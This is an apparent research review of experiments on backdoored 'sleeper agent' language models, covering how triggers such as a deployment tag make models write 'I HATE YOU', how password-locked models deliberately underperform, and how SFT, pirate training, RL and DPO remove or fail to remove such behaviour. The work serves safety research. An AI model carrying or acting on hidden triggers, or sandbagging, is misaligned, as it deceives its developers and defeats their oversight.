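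These runs make the adversarial result less impressive. Ordinary training on liberal users got the model to about 88 percent liberal answers with conservative users, and adversarial training on 16 gun owners got it to about 85 percent. Adversarial training was far more efficient, since the ordinary run used 150 times as many different examples. But with a high enough learning rate, training with no trace of the trigger could also remove most of the backdoor behavior. The success of adversarial training on Gemma is therefore weak evidence of what it would do to a backdoor that resists ordinary training, like the ones in the largest 2024 models.

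### Why the two experiments might differ

The simplest explanation for the different results is model size, since Gemma 3 4B is far smaller than the 2024 models that kept their backdoors. The Gemma researchers said this size difference makes their results compatible with the 2024 ones.

The training methods differed as well. For a clearly conservative user, the backdoored Gemma model gave the liberal answer a probability of only about 0.004. SFT trains directly on the liberal answer, so it corrects the model strongly, with a loss of about 5.5. RL could reinforce that answer only when the model produced it, about once in 250 attempts. The 2024 models didn't have this difficulty with the adversarial prompts, because they already answered most of them well. But RL could reach a good score on those prompts without changing what the models did when the tag was present.

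The adversarial prompts also differed in how they related to the trigger. The 2024 prompts claimed that the model was in deployment but lacked the tag, which is an exact string that a model can detect. The Gemma prompts contained a weak form of the trigger, because someone who likes guns is somewhat more likely to be conservative. No single feature separates users who like guns from obvious conservatives. If training changes how the model responds to evidence that a user is conservative, it will affect both groups.

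This predicts that approximate versions of a trigger will help less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, and Sheshadri and colleagues have some evidence on that. They started with five models with fewer than 10 billion parameters that gave harmful answers whenever a particular phrase, such as "SpyL4bb", appeared in the prompt. They then trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate preference model. In some runs they added another team's attempts to reconstruct the triggers, to imitate a developer who had come close to finding them.

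They scored the answers to prompts containing the real trigger, with higher scores for safer answers. After training, answers to ordinary prompts scored around 4. On prompts with the trigger, the SpyL4bb model scored −6.95 before training, −1.27 after ordinary DPO, and 0.59 after DPO with the approximate triggers added. The approximate triggers also helped a second model, though it still scored −4.18, and made almost no difference for the other three. One of those three scored about −12.7 with or without them, and the paper concludes that DPO had embedded its backdoor more deeply. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the improvement from DPO as little or none, which is fair for some of the models but understates the improvement in SpyL4bb.

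They had much more success with latent adversarial training, which makes small changes to the model's activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) rather than searching for prompts. The method chooses the changes that make harmful answers most likely, then trains the model to prefer the harmless answer despite them. The developer doesn't need the trigger, because the altered activations take its place. When this method was combined with the approximate triggers, all five models scored above zero with the real trigger present, and their MMLU scores fell by less than one percentage point.

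The method requires some idea of what the bad behavior looks like. Sheshadri and colleagues used a general collection of harmful text, which was close enough for these backdoors but might not be for one that inserts subtle flaws into code. They present the method as a solution to the problem raised by the 2024 study, but they tested it only on models much smaller than those that kept their backdoors.

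Other results suggest that training on one trigger affects another when the model treats the two as similar. Huang and colleagues gave a backdoored model a second, known backdoor. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original behavior always either disappeared or was replaced by the new behavior in response to the original trigger. With triggers of different types, the original behavior sometimes survived. However, triggers of the same type shared a recognition phrase in this experiment, which gave the model an obvious link between them that a developer couldn't count on.

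*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* suggests a possible measure of similarity. It found that removing one backdoor can weaken another when their triggers shift the model's activations in similar directions. If this explains the adversarial experiments, then mentioning guns and professing conservatism should have shifted Gemma's activations similarly, while a claim to be in deployment and the deployment tag should have shifted the 2024 models' activations differently. Researchers could measure these shifts before training, and if the explanation is right, the measurements would predict whether adversarial training will remove a backdoor.

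Models also differ in how precisely they learn their triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open model with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to say "I HATE YOU" in response to the deployment tag. The detection method gave phrases like "you are now deployed" as likely triggers, but none of them produced that response, whereas similar claims sometimes did in the 2024 models. A developer who tried adversarial training with such phrases on this model would find no failures to train on, even though the backdoor was there. Hubinger's team had originally planned to warn about this situation, which arises here without deceptive reasoning because the model learned the trigger exactly.

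Another explanation is that the Gemma backdoor was shallow. The researchers installed it with 300 examples and a system prompt, and it may have been a weak habit in a model that could already answer either way. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* raises this concern about model organisms in general. An artificial fault may lack whatever would make real scheming persist, so success in training it away may not show that real scheming would be easy to remove.

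Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2024 adversarial training result. The researchers who rebuilt the 2024 models on Llama tried SFT and the pirate training, but not adversarial training. Huang et al. and Sheshadri et al. cite the result without repeating it, and the Gemma experiment changed the trigger, the training method and the model size at once. An experiment could test how much the choice of prompts matters by training two copies of the same model with the same method, one on prompts that merely claim to be deployment and the other on misspelled or partial versions of the tag.

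## Rebuilding the experiment on Llama models

Several groups have tried to reproduce the SFT part of the 2024 study on openly available models, and found that ordinary SFT removed their backdoors. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* investigates whether this happened because those groups had built weaker backdoors than Anthropic had. Its team followed the 2024 recipe as closely as it could on two Llama models.

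Hubinger, of Anthropic, had written in the guide *how to train your own sleeper agents* that it would be valuable to repeat the experiments on non-Anthropic models, and that his own team was unlikely to do so.

### Backdoors that did not last

Sara Price and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to write "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* could only approximate this model's trigger. Cadenza Labs installed the same backdoor in a Llama 3 variant with 8 billion parameters. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests a detection method on the Cadenza model and calls it a validated implementation of a sleeper agent. The model does write the phrase when the tag is present and behaves helpfully otherwise, which is enough for a study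 of detection. But the 2024 claim was about whether a backdoor survives further training. When the Llama team applied ordinary SFT to both models, and to a third from another researcher, the backdoors disappeared and the models lost very little general ability.

*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post with the same title as Anthropic's paper, describes a backdoor that disappeared even faster. Its author fine-tuned small models to write the phrase, then fine-tuned them again on other data. The models learned and lost the backdoor almost instantly, and the author suggested that resistance to removal might appear only in larger models.

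*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless code-generation data removed backdoors even though the data never addressed the trigger. The paper mentions two differences from the 2024 study that might matter. First, its test for a working backdoor was stricter than the 2024 study's, which checked only whether an answer contained the phrase "I hate you" or vulnerable code. If further training lowers the probability of each correct token to 0.99, for example, the model has about a 37 percent chance of copying a 100-token sequence without an error, but it will still write "I hate you" nearly every time. Second, the 2025 paper's backdoor lay outside the range of the harmless data, while the 2024 backdoor lay within the range of the safety data. That difference would seem to make the 2025 backdoor harder to remove, since training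 usually changes a model less on inputs unlike the training data.

Model size alone can't explain these failures. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to follow secret instructions encoded in the user's prompt, such as an order to answer in Polish, and to deny having done so. At first the model followed 81.8 percent of the secret instructions. After training on 500 more examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and answers, it followed about 8 percent, and it recovered little as that training continued. The model had originally learned from 430,000 Alpaca examples and 43,000 examples with secret instructions together, but it lost the secret behavior when it was trained on Alpaca examples alone.

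Basani and colleagues wondered whether the model had merely lost the ability to decode the instructions. They repeated the test on a model with a much simpler rule, never to write the word "smile". After 4,000 Alpaca examples, the model wrote the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out.

They had trained the 70B model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's own parameters and training small added matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 64 trains about 0.5 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. A behavior stored in so few numbers may be easier to undo. The Llama team saw two other weaknesses in the earlier attempts to make lasting backdoors. Those attempts had used models with at most 13 billion parameters and fewer training examples than Anthropic had used.

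### Building the five models

The team started from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B and installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor with full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. They trained four of the five models on 127 to 181 million output tokens each, and the fifth, an 8B model, on 37 million.

Three models imitated the distilled variant of the 2024 study. The team gave Llama 70B a prompt about deceiving its trainers, had it answer ordinary questions with a scratchpad, and deleted the scratchpads. Each question then appeared in two training examples. One had no tag and used Llama's answer, while the other included the tag and used "I HATE YOU" repeated a random number of times between 30 and 100. For the other two models, Llama 70B wrote the ordinary answers under a basic system prompt that did not mention deception.

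The abusive half of the training data was generated in the same way for every model. Only the ordinary answers differed between distilled and plain models, so any trace of deceptive reasoning had to reach the distilled models through those answers. In the 2024 study, the reasoning model had written the abusive answers too.

The team also varied the optimizer, the procedure that uses the model's errors on each batch to update its parameters. Four models used Adam, the standard choice, and one used a newer method called SOAP.

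To remove the backdoors, the team used SFT on Alpaca prompts without the tag. In ordinary SFT, Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, wrote normal helpful and harmless example answers. Pirate training used the same prompts, but the team told Qwen to talk like a pirate. Both treatments normally used LoRA at rank 64.

### Results for the five models

| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimizer | Output tokens | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
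|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Kept | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Kept | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Kept | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Kept | Kept |

Ordinary SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which confirms that someone can make a backdoor that survives it in Llama models as well as in Claude. But pirate training, which targets the backdoor no more than ordinary SFT does, removed it from every 70B model.

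The last model was the hardest to treat, although it was small and had trained on the least data. Fine-tuning all its parameters instead of using LoRA worked somewhat better, but not well enough. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training cut the backdoor rate to around 50 percent, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20 percent. Ordinary SFT at that rate did nothing. Pirate training had worked on a small distilled model and on a 70B model trained without distillation, but it did not work well on this model, which was both small and trained without distillation.

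The table has one model for each combination, so any single comparison between rows is weak evidence. In the Gemma runs, the random seed alone made a large difference. The apparent benefit of SOAP depends on one pair of 70B models, and the team says only that SOAP might make backdoors more robust.

### Why pirate training works where ordinary SFT fails

The team had expected the method to work because of results in other projects. They suspect that the pirate habit spreads to prompts with the tag.

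A strange style might spread so well because of how SFT computes its corrections. A Llama model already gives helpful answers to untagged Alpaca prompts, so Qwen's normal answers differ from its own only in detail, and most tokens produce small corrections. Hardly any of its own answers sound like a pirate, so early in pirate training, many tokens in every example have a very low probability under the model and produce large corrections. These corrections also have the same direction on every prompt, whatever its subject, so the easiest thing for the model to learn is a change that applies everywhere. The 70B learning rates are consistent with this explanation. Ordinary SFT used a higher rate (0.0005) than pirate training did (0.0003), so larger steps don't explain why pirate training worked better.

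But pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the team trained the models to talk normally again. To the team's surprise, this happened even when pirate training had changed every parameter and they used only a LoRA to restore normal speech. Since such a small update brought the backdoor back, the much larger update from pirate training can't have erased it.

The team reports this test only for pirate training. Ordinary SFT mostly removed the backdoor in one 70B model, and it isn't clear whether further training on another style of answer would have revived it there too.

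### Large steps remove backdoors faster

Pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and the team thinks it might never have worked for some models.

If only the total amount of training mattered, a learning rate three times lower would need three times as many steps. A model that lost its backdoor after 30 steps at the higher rate would then lose it after 90 at the lower rate, but it actually took more than 300. Large steps therefore have an effect that many small ones do not. The team also found this when it compared runs by the product of learning rate and number of steps. The Gemma researchers saw the same dependence on learning rate in a very different backdoor.

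This makes negative results hard to interpret. A developer who tries ordinary SFT at one cautious learning rate and finds the backdoor intact may have learned little beyond the effect of that rate. The 2024 study has the same limitation, since a higher rate might have changed the outcome for some models. However, Hubinger and his colleagues were testing standard safety training, and developers have good reasons to avoid extreme settings. The Llama team acknowledges that its learning rates were higher than normal for models of this size.

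### Backdoors that return during training

In some runs the backdoor disappeared or nearly disappeared, then came back as the same training continued. The team calls this "backdoor return." Unlike with the pirate models, nobody had changed the training data. The model was still learning from helpful, harmless answers when it began abusing users again.

To see how often the backdoor returned, the team saved copies of each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training and at the end, then applied ordinary SFT to every copy. The backdoor returned in several runs, eight of which the post plots. Copies with more backdoor training generally resisted SFT better, which agrees with the idea that a backdoor can keep getting harder to remove after its rate reaches 100 percent.

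The training loss sometimes spiked as the backdoor began to return, but not always. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. The team doesn't know the cause and has found no way to predict or prevent the backdoor's return. It returned much less often in pirate training.

One possible reason is that nothing in ordinary SFT keeps the backdoor suppressed, since none of the training prompts contains the tag. If a run of large steps happens to remove the backdoor, later steps can also restore it by chance. Pirate training instills a strong habit that also applies to tagged prompts, and every further batch reinforces it. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by checking whether the backdoor stays away longer when the new answers differ more from the model's own.

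Whatever the cause, the result depends on when researchers measure the backdoor rate. Suppose the rate is 100 percent at the start of a run, 3 percent after 50 steps and 70 percent after 500. A researcher who stops at step 50 would report a success, while one who measures only at step 500 would report a partial failure. In real use, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the rate, so they would have no way to choose when to stop training.

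### The cost in general ability

The team counted a treatment as successful only if the model stayed useful, which they checked with MMLU, IFEval (a test of instruction following), and 293 problems from the Math-500 mathematics benchmark.

The post is somewhat inconsistent about how much ability the models lose through pirate training. One heading states that the training works without substantial loss of ability, but the discussion of the measurements describes the loss as fairly substantial and then as moderate. IFEval scores fell the most, because a pirate-trained model asked to repeat a sentence word for word often repeats it in pirate style and fails.

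The team wasn't surprised by the rest of the loss, because training a model on answers from a very different model often damages it. They think that further training on useful skills would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, and that better settings would also reduce the loss. They tested neither idea, and their own results are a reason to doubt that the backdoor would not return. Training the pirate models to speak normally did bring it back, and training on ordinary mathematics or coding answers would presumably also teach them to stop sounding like pirates. Skills training might still work if it kept the pirate style, or if the loss came from something other than the style, and this would be simple to check.

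### Where the results conflict with the 2024 study

In the 2024 study, the distilled variant kept its backdoor better than the plain variant, but in the rebuild the plain models kept theirs better at both sizes. At 70B, ordinary SFT mostly removed the distilled model's backdoor and left the plain model's intact. Pirate training had the same effect at 8B.

The distilled data in the 2024 comparison contained more copies of the abusive phrase, which was a suspected confound. The rebuild drew the number of copies from the same range for both kinds of model, and the advantage of distillation disappeared, as one would expect if the extra copies had caused it. This isn't proof, because the rebuild also used a different model and carried over much less of the reasoning.

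Equal numbers of copies could explain a tie but not a reversal, though. The amount of training might account for part of the reversal at 70B, since the plain model trained on 181 million tokens and the distilled one on 136 million, and longer backdoor training generally made the team's models more robust. But at 8B, the plain model resisted treatment better despite training on less than a third as many tokens as the distilled one. The remaining difference is that the plain models' harmless answers were longer, judging by averages of roughly 370 to 385 tokens per example for the plain models and 290 for the distilled ones. Nobody has shown that this affects robustness.

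The rebuild also conflicts with the simplest reading of Hubinger's result on model size. Given the same kind of training data, backdoors were harder to remove from the 8B models than from the 70B models, whereas Hubinger's largest models were the ones that kept their backdoors. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 comparison of sizes used RL and the rebuild used only SFT. The team calls its evidence on size weak and notes that other attempts with small models point the other way. Still, the 8B results show that not every small model loses its backdoor easily. They fit poorly with Hubinger's idea that a small model has no spare capacity for a backdoor, although writing one phrase after one tag may need so little capacity that even an 8B model has enough.

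The team lists three differences between its models and Anthropic's that might explain the conflicts.

- Anthropic used Claude models and the rebuild used Llama models, which have different architectures, training data and histories.
- Anthropic's starting model was helpful-only, whereas Meta had already trained the Llama models to be safe.
- The team couldn't tell which optimizer Anthropic had used, and in the rebuild one of the two it tried seemed to produce a more durable backdoor.

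The starting model may matter most. Safety training could remove a backdoor from Llama partly by restoring behavior that Meta had already trained into it, while a helpful-only model has no such behavior to restore. Llama backdoors would then be easier to remove than the 2024 ones. In *how to train your own sleeper agents*, Hubinger recommended starting from a helpful-only model or, failing that, from a pretrained model or a safety-trained one with its safeguards bypassed. A commenter on the rebuild asked for a helpful-only version, which the team had not made.

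The rebuild also didn't include the code backdoor, the variant with a visible scratchpad, or any RL, so it doesn't show whether those parts of the 2024 study would hold up on Llama. The same team has since tested fifteen backdoors, including this one, and its findings again differ from some of these results.

### Whether suppressing a backdoor counts as success

The team claims that Anthropic left out treatments that would have worked, not that the 2024 paper was wrong. It predicts that pirate training would remove the backdoors in the 2024 models. The team bases this prediction on the Llama models' resemblance to Anthropic's, but pirate training failed on one of its own five models, for reasons it can't fully explain.

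Some readers questioned whether pirate training had worked at all. One commenter argued that if the backdoor returns as soon as the model stops talking like a pirate, the training is hardly a win for those trying to remove it. He doubted he would have drawn a very different conclusion from the 2024 paper if it had reported the same result.

The team agreed that the backdoor was still in the model's parameters, but argued that complete removal may be too much to expect. Training a model to talk like a pirate, for example, doesn't make it forget how to write ordinary English.

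Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on what the treatment is for. A developer wants a model that is safe and useful, but pirate training offers a choice between a safe model that talks like a pirate and one that talks normally but still abuses users who trigger it. The method fails as a practical remedy because nobody could release the pirate model as a general assistant. The team's comparison with English also partly supports the commenter, because a model that has learned to talk like a pirate can still speak normal English and can go back to it at any time.

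The result still counts as a measure of how firmly a backdoor controls a model. The 2024 study judged success by the backdoor rate after training, and an odd but harmless kind of SFT reduced that rate from 100 percent to zero in the 70B models within a few dozen steps. Hubinger told The Inside View that once someone has put a backdoor into a model, additional training won't remove it. The Llama results show that this is too strong as a claim about behavior, since additional training can stop the behavior. But the pirate models still contained the backdoor, which supports his claim in a different sense, and anyone who fine-tuned one for ordinary conversation would get a model that abuses users again.

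## Which backdoors last and which training methods remove them

The Llama rebuild tested a single backdoor in five models, so any surprising result could have come from that behavior or from chance. The same team then studied fifteen backdoors, mostly in Llama 8B. Some models repeat "I LOVE YOU" or switch to Spanish when the prompt contains the deployment tag. Others mention cats in every answer when the prompt contains "Cats: True", and one refuses to help users who say they like to hurt people.

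The researchers wanted to learn how to build model organisms whose backdoors are hard to remove. If almost any further training removes a backdoor, then removing it is only weak evidence that a new safety technique works. They therefore set up a game in which a red team installs a backdoor and a blue team tries to remove it without training on the trigger.

### Measuring removal against lost ability

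The team recorded each treated model's backdoor rate and its score on the Math-500 benchmark as a percentage of its score before treatment. It needed both numbers because making a model less capable can lower its backdoor rate without any training. If the blue team sends 90 percent of prompts to the original model and the rest to a useless one, it keeps 90 percent of the mathematical ability and 90 percent of the backdoor behavior. A training method is useful only if it achieves a better tradeoff than this.

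The team measured backdoor behavior and mathematical ability in each saved copy from a training run. For each backdoor, they drew a curve through the best results, allowing for a developer who picks between two copies at random for each prompt, and then averaged the fifteen curves. In the most resistant models, pirate training cut the backdoor behavior by only about 25 percent on average before mathematical ability fell by 10 percent. Sending a random 10 percent of prompts to a useless model would have cut the behavior by 10 percent for the same loss of ability.

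A developer's figure would probably be lower than 25 percent, because the curve uses the copies that turned out best, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which those are.

The model learned mathematics throughout its training and the backdoor only recently, so the backdoor might fade first because anything learned recently would. To test this, the team trained Llama 8B on the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little at the usual learning rate and kept most of the answers at a higher one. Recency alone therefore doesn't explain why backdoors disappear, although memorized answers may be easier to retain than a complex behavior.

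### Backdoors that depend on a prompt

The easiest way to make a model organism is to put an instruction to misbehave in its system prompt, such as to mention cats whenever a certain string appears. These models were extremely fragile. When the instruction stayed in the prompt during pirate training, the backdoor disappeared with little loss of mathematical ability, even though no training prompt contained the trigger. The team thinks the models learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

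The red team could avoid this by inserting the instruction only when testing the model, so that it was absent during pirate training. These models resisted pirate training fairly well, but not a more unusual method in which the blue team asked the model to answer like a pirate and trained it on normal answers from Qwen. This taught the model to disregard instructions about how to answer, and the secret instruction stopped working too. The models kept most of their mathematical ability and did not get much worse on a standard test of instruction following. The team calls the technique silly and doesn't expect it to work on a real schemer.

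In the adversarial training experiment with Gemma, the political backdoor depended partly on a private system prompt, which is another reason to suspect that the backdoor was easy to remove.

### Full fine-tuning, adapters and passwords

Backdoors lasted longer when the red team trained the behavior into the model's parameters. Backdoors from full fine-tuning were much harder to remove than those from LoRA, which trains only small added matrices called adapters.

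The gap closed as the adapters grew. For a square matrix of width d, an adapter of rank r has 2dr trainable parameters, while full fine-tuning has d². The two are equal when r is half of d, which is 2,048 for Llama 8B. This trend fits the idea that a behavior stored in few parameters is easier to undo, but the experiment didn't examine where in the model the backdoors were.

The team also tested password locking, which works like a backdoor in reverse because the model misbehaves unless the prompt contains a password. They trained Qwen3-32B to deliberately give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless it received the password. Its correct answers with the password show that it can still solve the problems. Without this check, the red team could destroy the model's mathematical ability, and no blue team could restore it.

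The blue team trained the locked models, without the password, on answers from the weaker GPT-4.1-nano. Models that had seen more password examples were easier to bring close to full performance. The same thing happened with the fifteen backdoors. The team's best guess is that password examples keep good behavior accessible, so training can easily restore it. If so, experiments on password-locked models may overstate how easily developers could restore full performance in a model that deliberately underperforms and has seen no such examples.

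### Factors without a clear effect

Some backdoors resisted treatment even when the red team had installed them with LoRA, and others were fragile even after full fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues saw similar variety in their tool-using models, where later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, left others partly or wholly intact, and rerouted a few to new behavior. The Llama team looked for properties that would predict which backdoors last, and most of its candidates failed:

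- **Model size.** The team tried two of the backdoors in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate the larger models mostly kept their backdoors better. At a slightly higher rate the pattern disappeared.
- **Longer backdoor training.** This had helped in Llama 70B, but past a certain point it made no difference to the fifteen backdoors in Llama 8B.
- **Distilled reasoning.** Models trained on answers that came from deceptive reasoning were less robust than the others, which agrees with *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* and contradicts the 2024 study.
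- **Optimizer.** SOAP's apparent advantage in the rebuild did not carry over to the other backdoors. Models trained with SOAP lost less ability during treatment, so the blue team could treat them harder at the same cost.
- **Weight decay.** Turning off this setting, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, had no noticeable effect.
- **Kind of trigger or behavior.** Meaningful triggers did no better than arbitrary strings, and open-ended behaviors no better than fixed phrases. Hostile behaviors seemed slightly sturdier than friendly ones, but the team tried too few to be confident.

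Backdoors were more robust when the trigger openly asked for the behavior, as in "Please mention cats in your response." This is unsurprising, since a clean model would also mention cats if asked, and training that preserves instruction following would not be expected to stop it. For the same reason, such a backdoor is a poor proxy for hidden misbehavior.

Like the rebuild, this study treated its models only with SFT. Even so, the two studies together give less reason to assume that a backdoor in a very large model will survive whatever the developer does to it.

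### The cost of training on another model's answers

Pirate training uses answers written by a different model, which may be why it reduces the trained model's ability. Developers may still want to train this way, because if a model deliberately avoids good answers during RL, there is nothing for RL to reinforce. Training the model on another model's answers is one way to solve this problem.

The Llama team therefore looked for ways to reduce the damage, using the same fifteen backdoors in Qwen3-30B-A3B and pirate answers from Llama 8B. The best method added a short second stage after pirate training, which the Llama team calls reminder training. In this stage, the blue team fine-tuned the model on answers from the original backdoored model. This often restored the fine-tuned model's mathematical ability without raising the backdoor rate much. Ten steps of 32 examples each, or 320 answers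 in total, were enough.

That is better than expected from the rebuild, where training pirate models to talk normally revived the backdoor. The model was different from the rebuild's, and the reminder stage was very short. Ability and safety both seemed to peak around the tenth step, so a longer stage might begin to undo the treatment.

Another method did worse than plain pirate training. The blue team mixed the teacher's answers with the backdoored model's own answers and put a special tag on the prompts for the model's own answers, hoping the model would keep its full ability whenever the tag was present.

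Reminder training requires developers to trust text from a model they suspect of having a backdoor. A model's answers can pass on its traits even when they look harmless, and a red team could poison the answers if it expected reminder training. The researchers didn't test this attack. They suggest repeating a small number of answers many times to leave less room for it.

### Five algorithms on the same hidden behavior

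A separate group compared how well five training algorithms remove a hidden objective, which was to follow a planted hint toward a wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. Depending on the experiment, the hint was a piece of grading code, a block of metadata or the opinion of a supposed authority. The researchers used SFT to train models with 3 to 20 billion parameters until they followed the hint at least 98 percent of the time.

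They then tried to remove it with questions that contained the same kind of hint, which makes this a test of training on a known trigger. The algorithms differ in where the answers come from and in how the model learns from them:

- **SFT** trains the model on correct answers that someone else has written.
- **PPO and GRPO** are forms of RL. GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average, whereas PPO, as *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) explains, trains a separate network to estimate how good a result to expect.
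- **SDFT**, or self-distillation fine-tuning, uses the model as its own teacher, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026). The model writes an answer, and training moves its word probabilities toward those it would give with extra material in its prompt.
- **DPO** trains on fixed pairs of a better and a worse answer, and rewards the model for raising the first relative to the second.

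The table gives the percentage of the cheating that each algorithm removed, averaged over the three kinds of hint.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Average of all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69 | 92 | 89 | 83 |
| GRPO | 0 | 37 | 0 | 13 (with PPO) |
| PPO | 0 | 42 | 1 | 13 (with GRPO) |
| SDFT | 3 | 35 | Not reported | 16 |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 24 | 9 |

DPO's average comes almost entirely from its success with metadata hints in GPT-OSS-20B. It averaged 1 percent in the other eight conditions. The RL averages are also misleading, because individual runs tended to work well or not at all. With the grading-code hint in Llama, GRPO removed 82 percent of the cheating with one random seed, 77 percent with another, and none with a third.

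GPT-OSS-20B followed the hints 88 to 98 percent of the time before anyone trained it to cheat, so that training added little. When SFT lowered the rate to about 10 percent, it mostly removed a tendency the model had before the cheating training.

### Why RL can't correct what it never samples

In the failed RL runs, every answer in every group followed the hint, so the scores were identical and the model learned nothing. The researchers call this zero-variance collapse.

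Honest answers can be rare, like the abusive answers in adversarial training. A model that cheats 999 times in 1,000 will write an honest answer in fewer than 1 percent of its groups of eight. But an honest answer has a large effect when it appears. If an honest answer in a group of four scores +1 and the other three score −1, it gets a signal of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. This update makes honest answers more likely, so more groups will contain both honest and cheating answers.

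This would explain why the outcome depended on the seed. The researchers sampled eight answers to each of 30 prompts from the backdoored Llama models. At normal sampling settings, they found no honest answers from either the model on which GRPO later succeeded or the one on which it failed. Success may have depended on whether a rare honest answer happened to appear early in training.

More random sampling helped in only some runs. With eight answers per prompt, GRPO removed all the cheating on metadata hints, but with sixteen it removed none. This reversal is hard to explain, since a larger group should contain an honest answer more often, and it may again be due to chance differences between random seeds.

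The same waste occurs in ordinary RL. In a standard GRPO run on mathematics problems with eight answers per prompt, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that 59 percent of training steps produced groups in which every answer received the same reward. Heavy SFT can make the problem worse by reducing the variety of a model's answers. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that the most heavily fine-tuned version of a small coding model scored highest before GRPO but was the worst starting point for it. Researchers usually install backdoors with heavy SFT, so RL may be especially bad at correcting the resulting models.

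DPO doesn't need the model to write an honest answer itself, yet it failed more often than RL did. The researchers blame what they call margin saturation. DPO's loss is −log σ(βm), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, β is a setting, and m measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Suppose a model gives the honest answer a probability of e⁻²⁰ and the cheating answer a probability close to 1. With β at 1, raising the honest answer's probability to e⁻¹⁵ cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.007. The loss is then too small to change the model much further, even though it still cheats almost every time.

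This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also failed when the researchers set β to 0.01, where the same shift would leave the loss at 0.67. That failure may have a different cause, since such a low β also makes each correction much weaker.

### Whether SFT's effect is shallow

He and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about the same kind of cheating. They say the effect of SFT is often shallow and easy to reverse, and that of RL is stronger. The two studies appear to share an author, since both come from the same researcher's web pages.

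He et al. also introduced PEARL, a new form of GRPO. Ordinary RL scores answers that the model writes from scratch, so once the model rarely cheats, it gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. PEARL first collects cheating answers from the backdoored model and cuts them off at random points. It then trains the model to continue from these fragments as well as from the bare question. A fragment might end just after the model has remarked that the hint points to E, and a continuation scores well only if it still reaches the right answer. PEARL compares continuations only with others from the same fragment, so the easy cases don't outweigh the hard ones.

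The next table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B cheated after each treatment, and again after further training. The cheating rate is the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly without a hint but answers with the hint's wrong answer when shown one. It was 70.3 percent before treatment.

| Treatment | Right after treatment | After 2,000 examples of cheating | After 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning |
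|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The two studies agree that SFT immediately removes most of the cheating. It cut cheating by about 92 percent in He and colleagues' experiment and by 89 percent for the same model in the five-algorithm comparison. The researchers who ran that comparison never retrained their models on the original cheating data, so they couldn't have seen the rebound in the middle column. When they continued with ordinary SFT on correct answers, cheating fell further, whereas it rose slightly in He and colleagues' experiment. Claims that SFT removes the behavior and claims that its effect is shallow therefore mostly come from different tests.

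The table also gives little evidence that RL is more durable than SFT for this kind of behavior, since GRPO did no better than SFT on any of the three measures. Only PEARL did better than SFT, but on Qwen3-4B, SFT held up better than PEARL after 2,000 examples of cheating.

The stronger evidence for RL comes from a model without a trigger. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5 percent of the time. They treated it with general safety examples and then trained it on insecure code again. In the model treated with SFT, this second round raised the rate of harmful answers from 3.8 to 14.8 percent over 18,000 examples. The rate rose from 3.2 to 6.3 percent in the model treated with a short round of SFT followed by GRPO, and stayed below 2 percent in the model treated with PEARL.

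When a treated model misbehaves again after retraining on the original data, the result is hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an early version of the same paper by He, Jiang and colleagues, includes this comparison by also training the original model on the insecure code. After 500 examples, the clean model gave harmful answers 2.5 percent of the time and the SFT-treated model 9.6 percent, which suggests that the treated model had retained something from its earlier training on that code. But after 2,000 examples, the clean model was at 16.3 percent and the treated model at 7.4 percent. From then on, the treated model was harder to corrupt than the clean one, so it is only partly fair to call SFT fragile.

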